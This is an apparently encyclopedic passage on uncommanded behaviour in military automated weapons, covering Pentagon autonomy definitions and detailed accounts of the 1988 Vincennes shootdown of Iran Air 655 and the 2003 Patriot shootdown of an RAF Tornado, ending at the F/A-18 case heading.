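# Uncommanded behaviour in military unmanned and automated systems: the historical record

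## What uncommanded behaviour means and how incidents are investigated

In military use, uncommanded behaviour is an action by a machine that its operators did not order or did not intend. Armed forces have had machines capable of it since at least the Second World War, when navies began to fire torpedoes that steered themselves towards sound. Such machines now include automatic guns, air-defence missiles, drones and the computers that warn of nuclear attack. Most of the machines in the historical record followed fixed rules and contained little that a reader today would call AI. Their accidents are still relevant to the debate about more autonomous weapons because they show what has happened when armed forces let a machine make part of a decision.

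In September 2009 a US Air Force Reaper, an armed drone flown from the ground by satellite, stopped responding to its controls over Afghanistan and flew on towards the border until a crewed fighter shot it down. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but the crew believed they were watching an Iranian fighter descend towards them.

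### Three kinds of incident

The Reaper is a case of action without a command, in which a machine does something nobody ordered because of a fault, a stray signal or a lost link. The Vincennes is a case of a command given on wrong information, in which the machine does what people order, but they have misread the situation or been misled. The command with an unintended result falls between these two. The machine does exactly what someone set or programmed it to do, but the outcome is not what that person meant. For example, a torpedo built to home on the loudest propeller in range will home on the ship that fired it if that ship's propeller is the loudest.

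The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second radio link might have saved the Reaper, but it would not have helped a crew that misread an accurate display, or a torpedo whose designers gave it no way to identify its own ship.

A single incident can combine all of these. A drone that loses its link has suffered a fault, but what it does next usually follows a prewritten lost-link procedure, such as circling or flying home. If the procedure sends it into a mountain, what began as an action without a command has become a command with an unintended result. If the crew then misjudge where the drone is and order a fighter to the wrong place, wrong information is also a cause. The labels fit the steps in a chain of causes better than they fit whole incidents, and it is useful to ask which steps would have prevented the harm had they gone differently, since there is often more than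 one.

A runaway balloon is a hard case for the scheme. JLENS was a US Army system of large moored balloons in Maryland that carried radar to watch for cruise missiles. On 28 October 2015 one of them, about 240 feet long, broke its tether and drifted into Pennsylvania, trailing more than a mile of cable. The cable tore down power lines and left tens of thousands of people without electricity. The balloon had no engine, no route and no target. A fault had set it free and nobody had ordered it to leave, so on a literal reading this was an action without a command. But that reading would also cover a ship that drags its anchor or a truck that rolls down a hill, and the category would grow to include anything that comes loose.

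The JLENS case only just falls within the scope of this report, because a sensor and an automatic safeguard both contributed to it, unlike the case of the truck on the hill. Army investigators traced the break in the tether to a malfunctioning pitot tube, a sensor that measures air pressure. The malfunction caused the tail fins to lose pressure, which made the balloon unstable in the wind and increased the strain on the tether until it broke. A device on the balloon should then have deflated it automatically, but nobody had fitted the batteries. A workable test for borderline cases is whether a sensor, a program or a control link contributed to what the machine did. JLENS meets that test, but it is evidence about maintenance and safeguards and hardly at all about machines that make choices.

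### How people and weapons share control

Almost every investigation refers to identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a coded radio signal prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply automatically. IFF can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, or a friend whose transponder is broken or has the wrong code. An American Patriot missile battery received no valid reply from the British Tornado that it shot down in March 2003.

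A weapon in automatic mode fires unless a person stops it, while one in semi-automatic mode fires only if a person authorises it. Patriot has both modes. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists it with Phalanx, the rapid-firing gun that guards warships against missiles, and Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes. All three can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. A commander who puts such a weapon in automatic mode gives an order in advance, for a class of targets that nobody has yet seen.

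Supervisory control leaves the crew to watch an automated system and step in when it errs. A sailor at a Phalanx console in automatic mode has nothing to do until the gun turns towards the wrong object, and then has very little time to make it hold fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that short decision times and the speed of the machines turn this kind of supervision into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. However, the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which include much of the family of weapons with the longest history of accidents. Lack of time is also only part of the problem, since the Vincennes crew had several minutes.

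Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine it in Tesla's driver-assistance system, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and the air defences of the US Army and Navy. They warn that it can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. For example, an operator might fire at a track because the screen labels it a missile, although its speed and height suit an aircraft. The term should not cover every human mistake made near a computer, though it is sometimes used that way. In the Vincennes incident, the display was right and the crew went against it, and they might have held fire if they had trusted the display more.

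### The Pentagon's definitions

The closest thing to an official vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets the rules for weapons that do some or all of their own targeting. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023.

Its glossary defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or a system's inability to "perform as intended or designed". A weapon that follows a bad specification performs as designed but not as intended, so a command with an unintended result still counts as a failure. The department lists human error and faulty interaction between person and machine as possible causes, alongside malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and unforeseen situations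 on the battlefield. Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that this list repeats the one from 2012.

An unintended engagement means directing force at people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend" as targets of US operations. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The wording has changed since 2012. The older definition, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, covered force "resulting in damage" to things that "human operators" had not meant to attack. Under the newer wording, a shot that misses can count, and the commander's intentions matter as well as the operator's.

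An incident can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. The runaway Reaper was a failure but not an unintended engagement, because it attacked nobody. The Vincennes shootdown was an unintended engagement, because no one aboard meant to attack an airliner. The captain did mean to destroy that radar contact, however, so the definition works only if "intend" refers to what people believed the target to be. Whether the shootdown was also a failure depends on whether the crew are part of "the system", and the list of causes suggests that they are. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it covers neither JLENS nor an unarmed surveillance drone that strays.

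The department's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It explicitly rejects the interpretation that minimising failure means never firing the weapon.

The directive also distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons, much as semi-automatic modes are distinguished from automatic ones. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and even time the shot, but an operator must first have selected the individual target or a specific group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft rather than a whole type of aircraft. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, and its operators must be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before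 formal development and again before they enter service. The department waives that review for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack by objects such as missiles. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fit this description closely. Such weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and training, but the exemption shows how familiar the department considers the technology and its accidents.

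The 2012 directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing and attacking new targets by itself after losing communications. The 2023 version no longer states this. The prohibition arguably survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which may engage only what an operator has selected, but a designer now has to infer it.

These definitions stood unchanged through 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In July, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. Later that month, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions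 Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing definitions in the coming update. The deadline was 3 September 2026, so newer definitions may have replaced those above. The 2023 definitions are the relevant ones for American incidents from January 2023 to at least late July 2026.

The order met resistance over unintended attacks. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported on a letter to the defence secretary from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Such deception does not need a separate category, because false signals either lead a person to give an order based on wrong information or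 cause a weapon in automatic mode to carry out its settings with a result its owners did not want.

### Who investigates

Public knowledge of these events depends on who investigated them and why. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force usually runs two inquiries. A safety board works out how to prevent a repetition. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force does not use their testimony to punish anyone. The Air Force also withholds that testimony and the board's analysis from the public. An accident investigation board then starts from the factual material, interviews witnesses again and writes a public report. Its evidence can be used in lawsuits and disciplinary cases. Almost everything published about lost American drones comes from accident investigation boards, so the most candid accounts are generally unavailable outside the Air Force.

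Accidents with guns and missiles more often lead to a command investigation, in which a senior officer establishes the facts, judges whether people did their duty and may recommend discipline. The US Navy held one into the Vincennes and published it with parts removed.

Britain combines the functions differently. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013) describes an inquiry held after an incident that causes death or serious injury. It seeks to understand what happened and what changes to procedures or equipment would prevent another incident, and it does not assign blame. In practice the ministry also holds inquiries into costly losses in which nobody was hurt. Its published collection includes inquiries into the crashes of a Hermes 450 drone in 2011 and two Watchkeeper drones in 2014 and 2015. The collection also links to older accident summaries, which the air staff wrote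 for Parliament in non-technical language and which leave out much of the engineering detail that a study of automation needs.

Outside panels may investigate when an incident involves more than one country or raises doubts about an entire weapon system. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, examined the loss of Flight 655, and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, reviewed Patriot after its attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. Such panels can ask whether the weapon itself was a mistake, but they seldom control the evidence and depend on what the service that fired the weapon is willing to hand over.

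The kind of inquiry affects which cause investigators report, even when they are all honest. A board that has to establish responsibility compares what people did with what the rules required, so it quickly notices an operator who skipped a step but can easily give too little weight to a confusing display that met its specification. A board charged with prevention has more reason to name the display, because a display can be changed. In the JLENS case, people with different roles could correctly name different causes. An engineer would name the pitot tube, a disciplinary officer would name whoever left out the batteries, and an auditor of the programme might ask why so large a balloon hung on a single cable within drifting distance of towns.

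The standard of proof also affects whether investigators name a cause. For years the president of an Air Force accident board could name one only on clear and convincing evidence, and otherwise could cite only factors that had "substantially contributed". The service later lowered the standard to a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Of two similar crashes a decade apart, one can therefore have an official cause and the other none, although the investigators knew about as much in each case. Establishing a cause is hardest for drones, which often crash in hostile or remote country where nobody can recover the wreckage.

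## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

In the spring of 1988 the US Navy sent an Aegis cruiser into the Persian Gulf for the first time. Iran had been building launch sites for Silkworm anti-ship missiles around the Strait of Hormuz, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered Aegis the best available defence against them. The crew of the cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, six weeks after the ship joined the Gulf force.

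The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded the position, height and speed of every contact and most of the crew's button presses, but not those at the captain's console. The report also includes comments by Crowe and by General George Crist, the head of Central Command, the American headquarters for the region.

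### What Aegis did

Aegis combines a radar, computers and missiles in one system. The radar detects aircraft and ships, and the computers give each one a track number and follow its course, speed and height. The crew work at consoles in the combat information center, the darkened room from which they direct the ship in combat. An operator can select, or "hook", a track and read its details on a small panel called the character read-out. In 1988 four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and senior officers the overall situation.

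None of this equipment could recognise a type of aircraft. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do so, and the radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. People labelled the tracks, except that the computers automatically marked certain unknown tracks as "assumed enemy" if they were above 55,000 feet and moving faster than 1,150 knots. The Airbus, climbing at under 400 knots, was far from meeting those conditions. Only the captain or his tactical action officer could release the missiles. One of the ship's Phalanx guns was in automatic mode that morning, but "hold fire" was on and the gun played no part.

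The crew received IFF replies in two ways. Aegis sent an IFF query to each track about once a minute and attached the replies to that track. Operators also had a separate device, the remote control indicator, which displayed any reply from a chosen distance, even if it came from an aircraft other than the one selected. Airliners and military aircraft both reply in Mode III. Mode II is a military mode, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped with it.

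### The seven minutes

The crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported fire from Iranian Revolutionary Guard speedboats, and the ship went after them with a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery. The two ships opened fire at 10:13, Iranian time. At 10:17 Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The Vincennes's radar detected it at once, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up.

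An operator labelled Flight 655 "unknown assumed enemy" because the American task force's standing guidance required that label for every track that began in Iran. A transport plane that took off about seven minutes later received the same label.

The identification supervisor could not find the flight in the airline timetable. The ship had received a list showing that Flight 655 left at 09:50 on Sundays and Tuesdays. It was a Sunday, but the flight was 27 minutes late. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the Navy's history director, also blames the dark room and a difference in time zones.

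The supervisor then made a worse mistake while using the remote control indicator to request identification codes from the airliner, which he had hooked as it left the runway. The indicator accepted replies only from a set distance, known as the range gate, which the operator had to move by hand because it did not follow the hooked aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor left the gate in place for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still collecting replies from around Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals far beyond their normal range. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered in Mode II with code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Aegis computers recorded only one identification code from the airliner, Mode III, code 6760.

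At about 10:20 the supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. His colleagues had reason to believe him, because Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Someone tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

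From 10:19 operators broadcast warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, but the airliner did not answer. The task force had told arriving ships in a briefing that commercial aircraft would not reply on the military frequency. On the international one, the Vincennes addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course and speed, wording that Fogarty judged ambiguous. He thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor that frequency. According to a 1993 U.S. Naval Institute critique, which cites the Navy's report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, only one transmission was unmistakably meant for the airliner. The frigate USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch. American crews had little practice challenging airliners, which received only two of the 150 challenges that ships in the Gulf had issued over the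 previous month.

At 10:21 the crew of the Vincennes told the task force commander that they would shoot at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. By then the forward gun had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the consoles. At 10:22 the airliner reached 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet. Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it.

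Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed the air picture to the senior officers, began to report that it was descending, although it climbed throughout its flight. According to the investigation, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles away.

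### Why the crew believed in a descent

The U.S. Department of Defense report places the recorded altitudes next to what members of the crew remembered. The two diverge sharply in the last 15 miles:

| Moment | Recorded altitude | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 22 miles away | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 miles away | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,800 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10 miles away, missile launch | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft; 7,800 ft |
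| 8 miles away, impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

Fogarty could not account for the difference and asked for a Navy medical team with experience of combat stress. The team arrived after the hearings had closed, and the report adopted its suggestion of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator had no doubt that he was watching an F-14. He also worried that the gun battle would make the officers forget the aircraft, so he spoke up in every gap on the circuit, and towards the end he was shouting. The read-out at his own console would have shown a steady climb.

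There is good evidence that the crew were under strain. The officer in charge of anti-air warfare, who had qualified only through on-the-job training, repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons as he tried to authorise the missiles. The missile operator had to repeat a request for a guidance radar more than 20 times. Several people misremembered the airliner's civil code and height. One controller gave a height of 7,800 feet, which was correct 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Some witnesses may therefore have described a real descent but placed it before the launch. That cannot explain the calls Rogers heard before he fired, but it makes the testimony a poor guide to what the consoles displayed. There is no better guide, because nobody recorded the ship's internal voice circuits.

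Rogers rejected the stress explanation. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes a passage that Rogers had published from the medical team's draft, which called it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misread their displays in the same way. But these people shared voice circuits, and Crowe doubted that they had reached their conclusions independently, which weakens the objection. Five psychologists who testified to Congress that October did blame predictable failures of judgement under stress, but they relied on the published report and its endorsements and had not examined the crew.

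Scenario fulfilment better explains why someone might accept a wrong altitude than where that altitude came from. Fogarty's simpler suggestion was that the coordinator may have called out ranges, which were falling, and his listeners took them for altitudes, or that he may have confused the two on his read-out. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away, which fits this suggestion rather well.

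Rogers believed that the crew had read out the altitude of a different aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis written with Rogers's cooperation, describes how this could have happened. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The Sides, which shared radar data with the cruiser over a data link, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. Another American ship then happened to assign 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, and a British warship passed that track along the link. As the airliner neared 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the airliner on the screen, and got data for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

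The tapes confirm part of this. The British ship did transmit a friendly aircraft as 4474, and at 10:22 someone aboard the Vincennes hooked that track for five seconds. The aircraft was at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled the supposed F-14's speed as 445 and 450 knots. Those speeds fit the A-6 better than the airliner, which never exceeded about 385 knots. Cox accepts the explanation. Fogarty's report dismisses any track mix-up because no two aircraft had the same number during the period in question. That doesn't rule out Dotterway's account, in which the aircraft had the number one after the other.

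Other objections are more serious. The A-6 was 110 miles away, and anyone who read its altitude could have read its distance too. Its track dropped out of the system about 40 seconds after that five-second look, at or before the moment the coordinator began reporting a descent. The coordinator remembered the change of number. Rogers's question and the answer come from a talk and interviews he gave two to four years later. Dotterway also supports the case with graphs that split the crew's recollections into those that match the tapes and those that do not, with a separate line through each group. The second line would slope the wrong way whatever had caused the errors, so it is weak evidence for a second aircraft.

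The reused track number might explain one wrong answer at around 20 miles, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the repeated calls in the last half-minute. The explanations could also work together, since a crew expecting an F-14 would readily believe a single report of a fast, descending aircraft. *The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) still presented the track numbers only as a possible explanation.

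The displays made the error hard to catch, whatever its source. The large screens could not show altitude. An officer who wanted it had to select the aircraft's track and find one figure among many on the small read-out, then look again later to see whether it had risen or fallen. Rogers did not normally use his read-out, and he had his screen set to the speedboats. His air-warfare adviser had a read-out directly in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without checking the altitude there. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

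### What Fogarty and Crowe concluded

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that nobody had been negligent. He rated Aegis's performance as excellent and added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. Crowe agreed that Aegis had "performed as designed".

Both men nevertheless asked for changes to the design. Fogarty wanted an option to display altitude on the large screens and a range gate that would follow the hooked aircraft. Crowe asked for the words "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and for more work on how the displays could separate crucial information from the rest. After visiting a mock-up, he thought a captain should not have to keep shifting his attention between displays. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any important report that came in just as the captain was about to fire. Fogarty's training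 proposals included live missile exercises in which some of the target drones would fly like airliners.

Crowe reviewed the crew's errors and concluded that none had been critical. He argued that the contact would still have been an assumed enemy without the F-14 label. Without the Mode II reply, it could still have been an attacker hiding its identity, and even an aircraft at 13,000 feet could have attacked from nine miles. In his view, the real difficulties were beyond Rogers's control, including the gun battle, the airfield the aircraft had come from, its course, its silence and the lack of time.

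If Crowe's defence of the captain was right, a crew that had made none of these mistakes might still have fired, and any late and silent airliner flying from Bandar Abbas towards an American ship in a fight was in danger. Crist disagreed about the altitude, and thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He also ordered a correction to the guidance that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy, the change that most directly addressed the danger implied by Crowe's argument.

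Crist had censured one officer, whose name is redacted in the released text. In a second released copy of the report, from the U.S. Department of Defense, Crowe recommends cancelling the censure and Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, orders it withdrawn. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

### Criticism of the inquiry

Doubts about the inquiry began before the Pentagon released it. Time reported leaked findings that contradicted Crowe's first public statement, in which he said that Aegis had tracked the aircraft descending at 7,500 feet. Some in Washington suspected that "human error" was a convenient verdict for a Navy whose carrier groups depended on Aegis. The suspicion does not hold up for the radar, because the crew of the Sides also saw the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civil code. It is more plausible for the displays, which could have been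 badly designed even if they worked as intended.

The ship's location drew more damaging criticism. Fogarty found that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, but according to Cox, the Navy at first kept this from the public. Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. In their radio warnings, the crew had also said the ship was in international waters.

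The U.S. Naval Institute critique goes further and challenges the claim that the speedboats were attacking. By its reconstruction, the cruiser crossed the 12-mile limit about three minutes before it opened fire. It received permission to shoot a minute after crossing, and the boats did not turn towards it until a minute after that. Crowe himself gave the time of the turn in testimony to Congress in 1992. The critique also cites the helicopter pilot's sworn admission that he had flown closer to the boats than his orders allowed. Cox thinks the Iranians' burst of fire near the helicopter was probably a warning.

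These details affect who was to blame for the loss of the airliner. Crowe reasoned that the Iranians had started the fight at sea, so their actions were "the proximate cause" and Iran bore the principal responsibility. Fogarty had said only that Iran must share the responsibility. Crowe's argument is much weaker if the Americans chased the boats into Iranian waters. Crowe also called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and respond significantly negligent, although Fogarty had offered an innocent explanation and the investigators had no flight recorder. Iran did bear some blame, because the control tower at Bandar Abbas had warned airliners about fighting in the past but gave Flight 655 no warning that morning.

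The inquiry was also not well placed to criticise the people above Rogers. Fogarty was on Crist's staff, and he was reviewing a decision that the region's task force commander had approved. He held a week of hearings and signed the report 25 days after the shootdown. Roberts cites reports that his team never interviewed commanders aboard the carrier Forrestal or the officer in Bahrain who directed the surface ships. She writes that, according to Rogers, the team received a briefing on the track numbers, but she found no evidence that it used the data.

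### The part the interface played

The Vincennes shot down Flight 655 on a command based on wrong information, and the interface contributed most clearly to the false identification. The remote control indicator displayed what was probably a genuine reply from a military aircraft while the supervisor had a different aircraft selected, and it did not show that the reply came from another aircraft. A range gate that followed the selected aircraft would probably have prevented this.

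The correct altitude was available on several consoles, but the interface made checking it harder than listening to spoken reports. A large screen showing altitude might have changed Rogers's decision. He had already held his fire at 20 miles because one piece of evidence did not fit, so he was still open to persuasion. But even with that screen, he would have been in a gun battle, with a silent aircraft closing at six miles a minute and a rule requiring him to assume the worst.

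Excessive trust in the machine did play a part, but on another ship, the Sides. It had a less capable radar, and its captain, David Carlson, had also heard that the contact was an F-14. He decided that it was no threat because it was climbing, slow, emitting no radar signals and not heading for his ship. He was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he would shoot. By his own account in the U.S. Naval Institute critique, he then reasoned that an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something he did not, and he never radioed his doubts.

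## Patriot missiles and two coalition aircraft, 2003

Patriot is a truck-mounted air-defence missile system that entered service in the early 1980s. By 2003 the US Army was training its crews to trust the system as a matter of course. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft less than two weeks apart. They hit a British Tornado on the night of 22 March, killing its pilot and navigator, and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April, killing its pilot. The Patriot crews had accepted displays that showed an enemy missile where there was none, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had acted against a correct display.

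### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a truck called the engagement control station, where two soldiers sit at consoles. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. Several batteries answer to a battalion command post, which normally sends them a wider picture of the sky over a data link.

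The radar tracks an object's position, speed and height. The computer compares this flight profile with stored criteria and classifies the object as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so a Patriot crew that sees one coming is probably its target. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, states that the lack of an IFF reply also counts towards a hostile classification.

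In a Patriot battery the computer labelled the tracks, a job people had done aboard the Vincennes, and the label largely determined what the crew were allowed to do. The Defense Science Board (2005) notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the 2003 war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly when the computer misclassified it as a missile.

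The best-known critic of Patriot is John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the system in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes the semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond Hawk, the missile system that preceded Patriot, and the automatic mode as a much larger one. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. That conversation is the only source for this account, though the account fits the way the mode works.

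Safeguard's crew only gave permission to start, and the computer then ran the engagement. That suited a weapon meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where little else would be flying and its owners would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where misclassification is much more likely. Hawley mainly objects that its automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement under way. He calls the logic "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

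Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes roughly match the fifth and sixth steps of a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces. At the fifth step the system acts only if the operator approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. Although these steps are adjacent, if the crew cannot decide, Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

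When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but none ended in a shootdown, and the Army had great confidence in the mode afterward.

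### The Tornado

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at 17,938 feet, when a Patriot missile struck it. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, had seen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

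The RAF's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It named eight contributory factors:

1. Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
2. the rules of engagement for such missiles
3. Patriot firing doctrine and crew training
4. the battery's autonomous operation
5. the battery's IFF procedures
6. the condition of the Tornado's own IFF
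7. aircraft routing and airspace control
8. the orders and instructions given to aircrew.

The criteria were broad because the programmers had drawn them from the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. A jet descending towards its base fitted them. The board thought the computer should have used much tighter criteria, based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found the rules of engagement too weak, because nothing in them stopped a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft once the computer had mislabelled it.

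IFF should have prevented that label. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found that it worked. A British air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, but it did not report the aircraft either, and the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during its flight. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply. Some failures of that kind triggered no cockpit warning, so the navigator could have found nothing wrong when he checked the switches at the proper times. The board concluded that he had not switched the set off, by accident or on purpose, although news stories had suggested that the airmen forgot to turn it on.

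The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board held that this made the accident more likely. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, likewise treats Mode 1 as the missing second check. Mode 1 would have helped only if the Tornado could still have answered in that mode. A power failure that disabled the aircraft's whole IFF set would have prevented replies in both modes, and the published summary does not establish how much of the set had failed.

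In the fourth factor, "autonomous" means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that a machine chose its own targets. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link and saw only what their own radar showed them. The board thought that a fuller picture would probably have helped them to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. McCarthy connects other failures to the missing data link, which would normally have carried the IFF codes. The crew could have typed in the codes and narrower missile criteria if someone had read them out over the radio. McCarthy worked from the published inquiries and had no new evidence, but he makes a good point that the battalion could have fixed both problems by radio before the attack, even if the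 relay was too slow to use during it.

The double meaning has since caused confusion. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, published a few months after the invasion, reported that an Army briefing recommended operating such systems manually, and quoted the briefing in support: "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." In the Army's usage, that sentence most naturally means that batteries should be kept connected.

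The time the crew had to decide is also uncertain. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute, and that if they had waited, ZG710 would probably have been classified differently as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The longer figure may, for example, cover the whole period from the first warning to the last moment for firing, and the shorter one only the part left for a decision. In either case, the Army had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.

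The last two factors concern flight planning. The board found that the Tornado had kept to the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, although early reports said it had missed the corridor set aside for friendly aircraft. It also found that whoever wrote those procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were. The instructions for flying without IFF were misleading, but even clear ones could hardly have helped a crew who did not know their IFF had failed.

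It is uncertain whether the battery was in automatic mode. According to the British summary, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile. Hawley, however, blames both shootdowns on the Army's habit of using the automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic". The crew either ordered the launch on wrong information or let the system fire according to its settings, with a result nobody intended. Given what the Army had taught the crew, the Tornado might have been shot down in either mode.

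### The F/A-18

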